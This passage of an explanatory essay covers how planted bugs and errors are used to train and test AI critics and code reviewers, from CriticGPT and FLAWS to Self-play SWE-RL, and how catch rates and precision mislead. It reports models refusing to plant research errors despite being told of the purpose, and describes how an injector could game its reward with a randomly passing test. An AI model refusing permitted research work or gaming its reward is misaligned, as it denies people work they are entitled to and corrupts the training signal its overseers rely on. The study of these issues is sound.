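Repairing a bug is a different task from finding one, and the repair model could see which tests had failed. Undoing a small edit to a correct program may also be easier than fixing a program whose approach was wrong from the start. Still, these annotators were not trying to fool a critic, and their bugs were relatively easy. The difficulty of McAleese and colleagues' planted bugs may therefore be due more to the contractors' instructions than to planting itself.

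### Bugs that somebody had already caught

The detected bugs are natural, but they are a biased sample of natural bugs because they exclude any that every rater overlooked. A critic would be most useful for catching those.

The bias can be large. Suppose ChatGPT's programs contain 100 obvious bugs and 100 obscure ones, and that any rater catches 80% of the obvious bugs and 10% of the obscure ones. The first rater will find 80 obvious bugs and 10 obscure ones. A second rater tested only on those 90 bugs will catch 64 of the obvious ones and one of the obscure ones, or 72%. On all 200 bugs, the same rater would catch 45%. The second rater's score is inflated because the first rater missed most of the obscure bugs, which kept them out of the test.

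The planted bugs were therefore harder than the natural bugs that people catch, but not necessarily harder than natural bugs as a whole. Similarly, raters' preference for CriticGPT's critiques on detected bugs shows only that the critic is useful for errors of a kind that people can find without it.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of code, shows how selective people's lists of bugs can be. It took 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. AI coding agents then searched the same code. The best run found 20.8% of those bugs, and no more than 8.1% of the agent's reports in any run matched one of them.

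The maintainers' list was apparently incomplete, since most of the reports that didn't match it seem to describe real bugs. A panel of models tried to reproduce each bug in a sample of these reports and confirmed 84% of them. One person graded 180 reports, some of them matched, without seeing the panel's verdicts. Where both reached a conclusion, they agreed 93% of the time.

The agents and the maintainers also tended to find different kinds of bugs. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison, made up 19% of the agents' reports and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a type of input the program was supposed to accept made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues suggest that people find bugs that cause visible failures, while agents reading the code notice faulty logic with subtle effects. Maintainers of a large project hear from its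 users and may choose not to fix a minor bug, so these figures don't apply to raters reading short ChatGPT answers. They do show that a reviewer can score poorly against a list of bugs found by people even when most of the reviewer's own reports are correct.

According to *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), most existing benchmarks for automated code reviewers take the comments that human reviewers happened to leave on a piece of code as the correct answer, although those comments are noisy, incomplete and variable. Planting bugs avoids relying on what an earlier reviewer noticed, but it limits the test to errors that the people planting them thought of.

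### Could a model recognise the tampering?

McAleese and colleagues tested whether the contractors' edits had a recognisable style by training classifiers to read a program and predict whether a contractor had tampered with it. Half of the test programs had been tampered with, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Small classifiers performed poorly, and accuracy rose steadily with model size.

The small models did poorly, so the tampered programs probably had no crude giveaway such as odd spacing or a favourite variable name. The large models may have done better because they understood the bugs, or because they noticed that one line didn't fit with the rest. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a test with sham edits, which change a line without adding a bug, could.

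In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, CriticGPT and the other critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so at least in those cases they were not relying on the same clues as the classifier. The classifiers' training data also included a large amount of other good and bad code, so they were not purely detectors of editing.

### The test on contest problems

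In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues used natural bugs that no person had needed to notice first. They gave ChatGPT difficult programming contest problems, which come with tests that a correct solution must pass. They generated many attempts to get pairs of solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution had passed, without running the code. Some worked alone and others could read a critique of each solution.

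The critiques made no significant difference. As the problems became harder, the contractors' accuracy fell, and the critics couldn't help because they couldn't find the bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, since ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve such a problem and the critic had only one attempt to work out why a solution was wrong.

The experiment used an early critic of about GPT-4's size, without the search, so it isn't a fair measure of the final CriticGPT. Contest problems are also unlike most of what people ask ChatGPT to program. But the experiment avoids the main weakness of the other evaluations, because a fixed set of tests identified the faulty solutions, whether or not anyone could see what was wrong with them. It also measured how well the critics helped people reach the right verdict, which was their purpose. The researchers did not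 test whether training with CriticGPT's help would improve ChatGPT, because that would have required running the whole process with and without the critic. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, and noted that a critic with consistent biases could undermine this.

### What later code reviewers learn from

In June 2024, OpenAI was beginning to give its raters critics like CriticGPT. By December 2025, it had a different system for reviewing code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe CriticGPT as an influence on their methods, but say it was built for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT read one short block of code and commented on faults located in a single place. The newer reviewer, part of OpenAI's Codex models, can read a whole project and run the code.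 It is also designed to comment less than a reviewer meant to catch everything, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

OpenAI has published little about this reviewer's training data. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a model trained specifically to review code and find critical flaws, without specifying where the flaws came from. In a talk that shares its title with the December post, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, said the training was meant to make the reviewer highlight issues that someone would want fixed. None of these accounts mentions planted bugs, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still trains on them.

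The accounts are clearer about testing. Experienced engineers rated whether each of the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects was correct and important. These ratings measure the reviewer's precision on natural bugs, but not its catch rate. To estimate the catch rate, Trębacz and colleagues used issues that an earlier model had reported and people had confirmed. They acknowledge that such a set contains only issues people have already identified and can't show whether a new finding is correct. The set has the same bias as the detected bugs of 2024, and it also leaves out issues that the earlier model missed.

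Comments on code are still hard to judge, which was one of the original reasons for tampering. According to Trębacz, even very experienced engineers struggled to judge a comment on code that they didn't maintain. She described dismissing comments on her own code, then discovering after an hour of investigation that the reviewer had been right. In CriticGPT's training, a contractor avoided this problem by knowing the bug in advance. OpenAI has since deployed the reviewer and watched how programmers respond. They change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and Trębacz sees such reactions as a source of further training data. These reactions come from real work on natural bugs, but there are none for bugs that the reviewer misses, so OpenAI also monitors how often approved code later needs a fix.

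OpenAI still uses planted errors in its tests. *Introducing Aardvark* presents an agent that looks for security flaws and reports that the agent found 92% of the "known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities" in a set of test projects. The figure combines natural and planted flaws, so a reader can't tell whether the agent was better at finding one kind than the other.

Evidence from outside OpenAI also favours data from actual use. OpenHands (2026), which develops coding agents, trained models to predict whether an agent's work would succeed. It calls these models critics, but they give scores, so they are judges in the sense used here. They were evaluated by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a successful piece of work above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Judges trained only on benchmark-style data scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on real outcomes. Training on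 whether programmers had kept the agent's code raised this to 0.69, although this was known for only about 4% of the work. The benchmark data did not consist of planted bugs, so the result isn't direct evidence against tampering. It does show that a judge trained on clean, well-labelled examples can do no better than chance at predicting real outcomes.

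## Errors planted by programs and language models

McAleese and colleagues' contractors planted several thousand bugs by hand. Programs and language models plant errors much faster. Some programs apply a fixed rule to a text, others break one step of a logical derivation, and language models write an error on request. These methods differ mainly in how the experimenter can tell that the result is wrong.

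### Fixed rules

Suppose a shop's program contains these lines:

```python
if total >= 50:
    delivery = 0
```

In a program that makes delivery free when `total >= 50`, a rule that replaces `>=` with `>` makes customers pay for delivery on orders of exactly £50. Other rules might change `50` to `51`, or swap `total` for another variable, such as `subtotal`. These rules take almost no compute to apply, and the original line shows what changed. But they don't depend on what the program is for, so they may correct a bug instead of planting one.

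More elaborate injectors look for a place where the error will have an effect. Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation*, describe Bug-Injector, which they built to test bug-finding software. It works from templates, each of which pairs a piece of faulty code with the conditions under which that code will go wrong. One template copies data to an address in memory. Its conditions are that the address is null, meaning that it points nowhere, and that there is more than one byte to copy. Bug-Injector runs the program's own tests, records the values of variables at every statement, and searches the record for a point that meets the conditions. In grep, a standard tool for searching text, it found a point where the variable `lastout` was null, and inserted this line:

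```c
memcpy(lastout + 0, prog, out_byte);
```

The line looks normal on its own, and a reviewer has to work out from the rest of the program that `lastout` can be null there. Bug-Injector also saves the test input that reaches the line, so anyone can run the faulty code.

A fixed list of bug types can also guide a language model. *WITNESSGYM* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten types from the documentation of a code-scanning tool, including reversed conditions and typing mistakes in the methods that compare two objects. A coding agent writes one of these bugs into code that an existing test runs, and the system rebuilds the program and repeats the test. If the test doesn't expose the bug, the agent sees the output and tries again. The researchers made 1,300 cases this way from six Java projects, for about $16,500, or $13 each.

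Repeating the test confirms that each bug has a visible effect, but it also excludes bugs that the project's own tests would miss, which are the ones that most need a reviewer.

### Breaking a step in a derivation

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the whole answer. To train one, developers need examples in which they know which step is the first to go wrong. In most subjects an expert has to find that step. In formal logic, a program called a prover can check whether one statement follows from others. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use a prover to make pairs of correct and faulty derivations:

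1. Build a correct derivation from a set of rule templates, with the prover checking every step.
2. Choose a step and give it an error that suits the rule it uses. A step that uses "if A then B", for example, can become one that wrongly infers A from B.
3. Recompute the later steps as if the faulty conclusion were true.
4. Check that the faulty conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. If it does, discard the example.
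5. Translate both derivations into ordinary sentences, with the same names and background in each.

The two derivations are identical up to the chosen step, so the position of the first error is known exactly.

In one example, the rule is that a character called London either grew up by the coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. The derivation has already shown that London grew up far from any coast, so London must have learned to navigate by sound. The faulty version treats the rule as "both or neither" and concludes that London did not learn to navigate by sound.

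Recomputing the steps that follow a planted error removes an easy clue. If the error changes 3 + 4 from 7 to 8 and the next step doubles the result, that step should give 16. If it still gave 14, a reviewer could notice the mismatch without checking the addition.

The prover's check doesn't catch errors in the order of the reasoning. In another example, the rules imply that a baker called Monkey Buns either enjoys baking and makes animal-shaped pastries, or does neither. The correct derivation shows that he makes the pastries, then concludes that he enjoys baking. The faulty one reaches the same conclusion but omits the step about the pastries. The prover could supply that step from facts already established, so it would not reject the conclusion. To catch such errors, Chi and Wang check the structure of the derivation, including whether it relies on a fact before establishing it.

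Some of these may not be errors. Both versions of the baker's story end with the same correct answer, that he never took over the family bakery. In another type, which makes up 5.9% of the 20,000 training examples, the derivation merely repeats a valid inference.

The prover also guarantees only that the derivation is logically valid, so the derivation can still contradict the story. The outline of London's story describes a childhood in a foggy coastal town, but the correct derivation concludes that London grew up far from any coastline. A reviewer who relied on the story could object to a step that the record lists as correct.

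### An error for every claim

Most answers contain no rule or derivation that a program can check, but an experimenter can ask a language model to write an error into them and explain why it is wrong. *FLAWS*, released in November 2025, used this method on 623 papers accepted by ICML, a large machine learning conference. The researchers chose peer-reviewed papers because they expected them to contain fewer existing errors. They also chose papers posted online after January 2025 so that the models under test were less likely to have seen the originals in training.

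Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 separately listed each paper's main claims, then wrote one error to undermine each claim. They were prompted to make each error a subtle conceptual mistake that the paper's authors might really have made. The error had to fit the surrounding text, and a reader had to be able to identify it from the paper alone. The models could edit several passages to keep the paper consistent, and had to return the original text, the new text and an explanation.

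A fresh copy of the same model then rejected any errors that were invalid, for example because the new text only pointed out a weakness the paper already had. It also rejected any that it estimated a reviewing model would find at least 20% of the time. Finally, it read the altered paper, having been told that a claim was broken but not which one, and tried to find the error. The researchers discarded every error it found.

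| Stage | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Left after removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Left after removing easy errors | 1,560 (39%) | 632 (7%) |
| Left after converting the papers to PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| Final set, with one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

The two final sets together make 713 pairs of a paper and an error.

Each model kept only the errors it missed in its own review, so a poor reviewer would keep more than a good one. The 39% and 7% therefore don't show that Gemini wrote subtler errors. The errors that GPT 5 kept were actually harder for other models to find. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, for instance, found 39.3% of Gemini's errors and 28.3% of GPT 5's. GPT 5 may have written subtler errors or just removed more of the easy ones.

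One of the altered papers is about academic reviewers who conspire to review one another's work. At many conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and a program combines each bid with a score between 0 and 1 for how well the paper matches the reviewer's expertise. In the original paper, the program halves the match score, and a bid doubles the result. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds 0.1 to the halved score. For a reviewer with a match score of 0.5, a bid now raises the total from 0.25 to 0.35 rather than to 0.5. According to Gemini's explanation, bids would now be too weak to support the paper's claim that conspirators could obtain up to 30% of the papers they wanted.

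A conference could reasonably use either formula, so the error is hard to notice. It is also hard to confirm, because the procedure doesn't include rerunning the experiment with the new formula, and Gemini's explanation is therefore only a prediction. Still, when two graduate-level machine learning researchers judged each of 58 sampled errors, they accepted 57. They rejected the other because a reader couldn't identify it from the paper alone.

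The researchers then gave the altered papers to five models and asked each to list up to ten passages that might contain an error, most serious first. GPT 5 did best. Its first passage was correct for 9.0% of the papers, and at least one passage was correct for 39.1%. It did worse on the errors it had planted itself, partly because the filter had kept only those it had already missed once.

These figures measure whether a model can point to the right place, since the models didn't have to explain what was wrong. For the paper about bidding, Grok 4 quoted seven passages from the description of the data and methods, and got credit because the sixth contained the altered formula. The list of correct passages also included the paper's statements that conspirators obtained 30% of their target papers, so a model could have got credit for quoting the paper's main result without noticing the formula.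 However, annotators who judged the answers by hand agreed with the automatic scoring in 246 of 253 cases.

Researchers have since tested newer models, but on other sets of planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* tests GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *SciReview*, for which experts rather than models wrote the errors, tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Because the errors differ, comparing scores on these tests, or on Litvak's, with GPT 5's 39.1% wouldn't show how much models have improved.

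### Making errors harder to find

The filter in *FLAWS* makes the test harder by discarding most of the errors the injectors write. An injector can also be designed to write harder errors from the start.

*Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes BUGFARM, an early method that chooses where to put bugs using the attention weights of the model that will later search for them. These weights determine how much each part of a text contributes to the model's representation of the rest. BUGFARM averages the weights, picks the 10% of statements in a piece of code that receive the least attention, and asks GPT-3.5 to put bugs only there. It then measures the weights again and discards the new version if the altered statements have become more prominent.

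In the paper's main example, a short function creates a collection, fills it and returns it. Two other bug injectors each changed one condition, and a bug-detecting model detected both changes. BUGFARM replaced the new collection with `null` and made the function end with `return null`. The same model failed to detect this bug, though a programmer would probably notice quickly that a function meant to return a collection always ends by returning `null`.

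BUGFARM's advantage was also uneven. CodeBERT, a small code model that the researchers had trained on real bugs, missed 68% of BUGFARM's bugs, compared with 64% and 59% of those from the other two injectors. A second model, NatGen, missed 39% of BUGFARM's bugs and the same share of those from one of the other injectors. Both models were right only slightly more than half the time on these tests, so their failures are weak evidence that the bugs were subtle. People also found BUGFARM's edits harder to classify, but they were judging whether edits that no test had caught were bugs or harmless, so some of the difficulty may have come from ambiguity.

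Qi and colleagues keep the bug unchanged and complicate the code around it, for example by changing how functions call one another or how data passes between them. After each change, they rerun the test to check that the bug still appears. The agents were told the location and type of the bug and had to write a test that exposed it. When the bug was a reversed condition, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases after one such change and 59% after ten. Experimenters can therefore adjust difficulty without changing the bug, although the result measures how hard it is to demonstrate a bug rather than to notice one.

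### Rewarding the injector

Self-play SWE-RL, first released in December 2025, trains the injector to plant bugs of the right difficulty. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) use one model as both injector and solver. As the injector, the model damages a program and deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As the solver, it sees what those tests originally required and tries to repair the program, typically eight times. The model learns from the results of both tasks.

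Before the solver starts, automatic checks confirm that the bug is real. Enough tests that used to pass must now fail, and every file the injector changed must contribute to the failure. The system tests the second condition by restoring one file at a time and checking whether at least one failing test passes again.

The injector's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that repair the bug:

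- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −α if the solver succeeds in none of its attempts or in all of them
- 1 − (1 + α)*s* in all other cases

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8. With eight attempts, this gives the following rewards:

| Successful repairs | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.125 |
| 8 | −0.80 |

The formula discourages invalid bugs most strongly, followed by bugs that the solver never repairs or always repairs. Aiming for bugs that are only just solvable is also risky. If the solver has a 5% chance of repairing a bug on each attempt, all eight attempts will fail about two-thirds of the time, and the injector will then get −0.8. Wei and colleagues estimate that the injector does best with bugs that the solver has around a 20% chance of repairing, though calculating this from the formula for eight attempts gives about 26%.

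Rewarding difficulty made little difference. The researchers also trained a version whose injector earned a reward just for passing the automatic checks, and that version repaired almost as many bugs in standard tests. They suspect that a single, noisy number carries too little information about what makes a bug hard.

An injector could also earn a high reward without planting anything useful. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, so that the solver would succeed at the ideal rate regardless of its ability and learn nothing. Or it could keep setting one type of problem and make it longer as the solver improves. Wei and colleagues raise these as theoretical possibilities. They recommend basing the bugs on a wide range of real code and keeping the injector close to its original instructions during training.

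The reward was not designed for training critics, and a bug that is hard to repair may be easy to find. For example, if an injector deletes a long function, the solver may struggle to rewrite it, but a reviewer might immediately notice that it is missing.

When the solver fails, its attempted repair can become a new bug for it to work on. These bugs contain the model's own mistakes as well as the planted errors. Another system, BugPilot, also uses accidental bugs, which agents introduce when they break existing tests while adding features.

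### Refusals, giveaways and repetition

Models sometimes refuse to plant errors. *FLAWS* told models in its prompt that the errors were purely for research, but they still refused some requests, citing policies against false scientific content. *FLAWS* discarded these cases and still got at least one error for each of the 623 papers. Refusals could matter more if they were concentrated in certain subjects, such as medicine, because the collection would then contain few errors from those subjects.

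A model may also reveal the error in the text it writes. Asked to corrupt the paracetamol advice, it might write, "The most you should take in 24 hours is ten tablets, although this exceeds the safe limit." A reader could find that error without knowing anything about paracetamol. The filter for invalid errors in *FLAWS* checks for such admissions, but it removed only 66 of 13,179 errors for any reason. Each model checked its own work, so the low number could mean that the errors were good or that the check was lenient. The annotators' verdicts suggest that most of the errors were good.

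Comments often give away errors planted in code. Wei and colleagues forbid the injector to leave comments such as "introduce bug here" or to keep the correct code in a comment. They also delete the project's version history, where the solver could look up the original. Kashyap and colleagues' published example from grep has the comment "POTENTIAL FLAW" directly above the inserted line. This didn't matter for the bug-finding software they were testing, which analyses what the code does, but a language model would read the comment. Anyone who reuses an older collection of planted bugs should remove such comments before testing a critic on it.

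Without detailed instructions, models tend to plant superficial errors. In early trials of *FLAWS*, they sometimes made only stylistic mistakes, so the researchers changed the prompt to require a flaw in the paper's central reasoning. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, they often got one-line changes such as `var = 0` to `var = 1`. They got more useful bugs when they told the model to remove substantial pieces of code. They got the best results when they also had it undo selected changes from the project's history, since undoing an old fix brings back a bug that a developer once made. These instructions affected the trained model more than the reward for difficulty did.

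Asking for more errors doesn't necessarily produce more kinds of error. Ibrahimzada and colleagues limited BUGFARM to three bugs per piece of code because additional ones were almost identical. In Chi and Wang's training examples, three of the eleven error types make up 54% of the total, even after the researchers adjusted the proportions to make the most frequent types less dominant. All three involve confusing "and", "or", "exactly one" and "both or neither". Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning.

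*FLAWS* has no list of error types, which should allow more variety. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* marks passages such as equations and theorems, lists the types of error that each could contain, and lets a model choose among them. A list makes it easy to see which types are missing, whereas the range of errors in *FLAWS* depends on what two models tend to produce. The *FLAWS* prompt also calls for new text that is "almost identical to the original", which favours altered statements over omitted ones.

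Missing statements can be the hardest errors to catch. In Litvak's test, the systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tests an automated auditor on 22 flaws made by rewriting a passage and 11 made by deleting one. The auditor, which used GPT-4o, caught between 86% and 91% of the rewritten flaws but only 45% of the deletions. For the six deletions it missed, it answered "unknown" because it couldn't find the section it needed. A test with only rewritten passages would not have revealed this weakness.

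## What a catch rate measures

An auditor that objected to every passage and every possible omission would have caught all 33 of those flaws, but its reports would have been useless. Testing on clean controls, which contain no planted flaws, reveals this problem because such an auditor would object to them too.

Suppose an experimenter takes 200 correct answers, plants one error in each of 100, and leaves the other 100 as clean controls. Two judges then pass or fail every answer.

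| | Faulty answers failed | Clean answers failed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective judge | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Judge that fails everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The second judge has the higher catch rate, although its verdicts carry no information. Its precision, the share of its "fail" verdicts that are right, is 50% only because half of the answers were faulty.

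The controls have to be correct for the measured false alarm rate to be accurate. If 5% of the supposedly clean answers contain a natural error, and a judge flags 90% of those, its false alarm rate will appear to be 4.5% even if it never flags a correct answer.

### Long lists of complaints

A critic can raise its catch rate by making more complaints about an answer, because each is another chance to name the planted error and there is no penalty for complaints that miss it. *AI code review benchmarks*, a survey by Qodo, which sells a code reviewer, points out this weakness in a test by Greptile, a competitor. Each pull request (a proposed change to a program) in that test has one target bug, and false alarms about anything else don't affect the score.

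Running a critic several times and merging its reports also raises the catch rate. If each run independently has probability *p* of catching a bug, the chance that at least one of *n* runs catches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026) reports that GitHub used this formula to explain why Copilot now gives each pull request to several AI reviewers. A 60% chance of catching a bug on one run rises to 84% with two runs and 94% with three. The real gain is smaller, because a model tends to miss the same bugs each time. Merging also accumulates false alarms. If each run objects to 5% of clean answers, three independent runs will together object to 14%.

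Publishing a complaint only if enough reviewers make it can limit false alarms. In GitHub's example, three reviewers examined a change to code that caches product details. All three noticed that the code gave an expiry time in seconds where the program expected milliseconds. Two noticed that a renamed product would keep its old name in the cache. One warned that the program would crash if a product was missing, but another file already handled that case.

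| Votes needed | Comments published | Precision | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two real bugs and one false alarm | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | Two real bugs | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | One real bug | 100% | 50% |

The catch rates in this example count only bugs that at least one of the three reviewers found. If the change had a third bug that they all missed, the catch rate could not have exceeded 67%.

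A cap on the number of reports also limits padding, but the score depends on the cap chosen. In *FLAWS*, GPT 5's score was more than four times as high with all ten permitted passages as with the first alone. A critic still loses nothing by making every report it is allowed, and some may be right by chance. Ten passages chosen at random from a paper with 200 would include a single altered passage 5% of the time. A cap can also be too low, since a critic limited to three reports can catch at most 60% of five planted errors. Publishing the catch rate at several caps, along with the number of false reports per answer, gives a fuller account. The number of false reports matters for critics because the false alarm rate is 100% whether a critic makes one trivial complaint about every clean answer or ten.

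*CR-Bench*, a benchmark for code reviewers, found that agents designed to identify every hidden issue can bury their useful comments among spurious ones. The three versions of GitHub's reviewer show a milder form of this tradeoff. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, reports that the most thorough version, Max, caught an estimated 67% of issues and left about two comments per review. The middle version, Balanced, caught 61% with just over one comment, and 75% of its comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of the three. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews and the other versions on a separate set of 1.4 million pull requests.

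### Noticing, locating and explaining

A catch rate also depends on what the experimenter accepts as a catch. Consider the paracetamol answer in which the injector changed the daily limit from eight tablets to ten. A reviewer might make any of these reports:

- "This answer contains a mistake."
- "The mistake is in the last sentence."
- "The limit of ten tablets is higher than the eight that the first sentence allows."

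The first report is enough if the experimenter wants only a verdict, but a reviewer can reach the right verdict by luck or for the wrong reason. The second would help someone correct the answer, but it doesn't show that the reviewer understood the problem, because a reviewer who thought the last sentence should mention liver disease could point to the same place. The third identifies the planted error.

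A stricter requirement lowers the catch rate. Tenki, another company that sells a code reviewer, credits a tool only if it comments on the faulty line, identifies the fault and explains its impact. Three language models vote on whether each comment qualifies. Strict rules like this need a judge, whose mistakes affect the score. A program can check a looser requirement, such as whether a quoted passage overlaps with the altered one.

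Two evaluations of the same product can give very different results. Greptile reported that its reviewer caught 82% of the bugs in a test drawn from five software projects. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* reports that Greptile's reviewer scored 45% when another company, Augment Code, ran its own evaluation on the same projects. With only 50 pull requests, either figure could be off by ten points or more, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Differences in scoring rules, settings or product version could also have contributed. All three companies sell code reviewers, so none is a neutral source.

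### When errors are rare

The selective judge's precision of 95% depends on the experimenter's decision to make half of the answers faulty. Let *p* now stand for the base rate, the share of answers that contain an error. Let *r* be the judge's catch rate and *f* its false alarm rate. Out of *N* answers, *pN* are faulty, and the judge correctly fails *rpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are clean, and the judge wrongly fails *f*(1 − *p*)*N*. Dividing the correct failures by all failures, and cancelling *N*, gives the precision:

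> precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the selective judge, with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, reviews 10,000 answers, 100 of which are faulty. It fails 90 of the faulty answers and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 15% of the 585 answers it fails are faulty.

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The judge is equally good in every row. A "fail" verdict multiplies the odds that an answer is faulty by *r*/*f*, which is 18 for this judge. Odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 18 to 99, in which case the answer is still probably fine.

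When errors are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching additional errors. At a base rate of 1%, a judge that catches 90% of errors and fails 5% of clean answers has a precision of 15%. Raising its catch rate to 100% increases its precision only to 17%, while halving its false alarm rate increases it to 27%. Combining repeated runs can lower precision. A judge that catches 60% of errors and fails 5% of clean answers has a precision of 11% at the same base rate. If it runs three times independently and an answer fails when any run fails it, the judge catches 94% of errors but its precision drops to 6%.

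Experimenters need many clean controls to show that a judge's false alarm rate is low enough. If the base rate is 1% and *r* is still 0.9, *f* can't exceed about 0.9% for at least half of the judge's fail verdicts to be correct. To show this with 95% confidence, the judge would have to pass about 330 clean controls without a false alarm. A test with 100 controls could not establish it, even if the judge passed them all.

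The formula applies to real answers only if *r* and *f* are the same as in the test. Errors in real answers can be both rare and unfamiliar. Bug detectors faced both problems when they went from artificial bugs to real code, and their precision fell.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Harlan Mills's 1972 method for estimating how many genuine errors a program contains, which software testers call error seeding, assumes that a reviewer catches planted and genuine errors at the same rate:

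> planted found / planted = genuine found / genuine

The only unknown is the total number of genuine errors, so the experimenter can solve for it:

> genuine = planted × genuine found / planted found

If someone plants 20 errors in a program and a reviewer finds 16 of them along with 8 genuine errors, the estimated number of genuine errors is 20 × 8 / 16 = 10, which leaves two undiscovered. In a student exercise from Cameron's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (2013), testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones, which gives an estimate of 300 real faults, 81 of them undiscovered.

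Now suppose the reviewer in the first example catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of genuine ones. The 8 genuine errors the reviewer found are then 40% of 20, so 12 remain rather than 2. The experimenter would see the same counts in either case. The formula's estimate equals the true number multiplied by the genuine catch rate and divided by the planted catch rate, so here it is half the true number. If the planted errors are harder to catch than the genuine ones, the estimate is too high.

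Small samples add uncertainty even when the assumption holds. Finding 16 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Dividing the 8 genuine errors found by those rates gives a total between about 8.5 and 14, before allowing for chance in how many genuine errors the reviewer found. Someone also has to confirm that those 8 findings are real errors. If two are false alarms, the estimate drops from 10 to 7.5. If the reviewer finds no genuine errors, the estimate is zero, even if they found only one of the 20 planted errors.

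*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions on 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 altered versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran on average before it failed. Both planted and original errors ranged from very easy to very hard to expose. They concluded that the two kinds were about equally difficult to expose, though similar ranges don't guarantee similar averages. They measured difficulty by running the programs, and a bug that almost never causes a failure could still be obvious to someone reading the code.

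Errors of the same type were not equally difficult to catch, which violated another assumption of the tested model. The estimate can still be accurate if the reviewer catches planted and original errors at the same average rate, so the choice of planted errors is important. Occasionally a planted error also corrected an original one, leaving one fewer original error to find.

### When a critic helps choose the errors

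Adversarial filtering makes catch rates unfair to the critic that did the filtering. Suppose critics A and B each catch 60 of 100 planted errors, and A is equally likely to catch an error whether or not B does.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| A misses | 24 | 16 | 40 |

An experimenter who wants a harder test keeps only the 40 errors that A missed. If the experimenter rescores the same outputs on these errors, A catches none and B catches 24, or 60%. The critics are equally good, but B appears far better because the test contains only errors that A missed.

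Running both critics again can reduce the bias. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are easy and 50 are hard, and that on every run each critic has a 90% chance of catching an easy error and a 30% chance of catching a hard one. Each critic catches 60 on average. A's first run will miss about 5 easy errors and 35 hard ones. On a new run over those 40, either critic should catch about 15, or 37.5%. This comparison is fair because the filter selected mostly errors that are hard for both critics. But if there are errors that A tends to miss and B tends to catch, the filtered set will include many of them, and A will do worse than B on every new run.

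The simplest remedy is a held-out filter, a critic that selects the errors but isn't one of those being compared. If critic C also catches 60 of the 100 errors, independently of A and B, then A and B should each catch about 24 of the 40 that C misses. C must not be closely related to A or B. If it is an older version of A, the two may miss many of the same errors, which would put A at a disadvantage again.

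Using several injectors and several filters makes the result less dependent on any one model, provided the experimenter reports the scores separately. Combining the errors that the filters select still puts the filter models at a disadvantage. If the test includes every error that A or B missed, it has 64 errors, and A and B each catch 24 of them, or 37.5%. An equally good critic not used as a filter would catch 60%. It is better to compare A and B on the errors that C selected, A and C on those that B selected, and so on. Different injectors help because a model may be unusually good or bad at recognising the kind of error it plants.

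An experimenter can also keep a random sample of the errors that the filter would discard. Suppose the test contains the 40 errors that A missed and 10 of the 60 that it caught, with each of those 10 counted six times. Critic A scores 0 + 10 × 6 = 60 out of 100. Critic B should catch 24 of the 40 and about 6 of the 10, for a score of 24 + 6 × 6 = 60. The overall score again estimates the catch rate on everything the injector wrote, and the hard errors can still be studied separately.

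### Answer keys made from reviewers' findings

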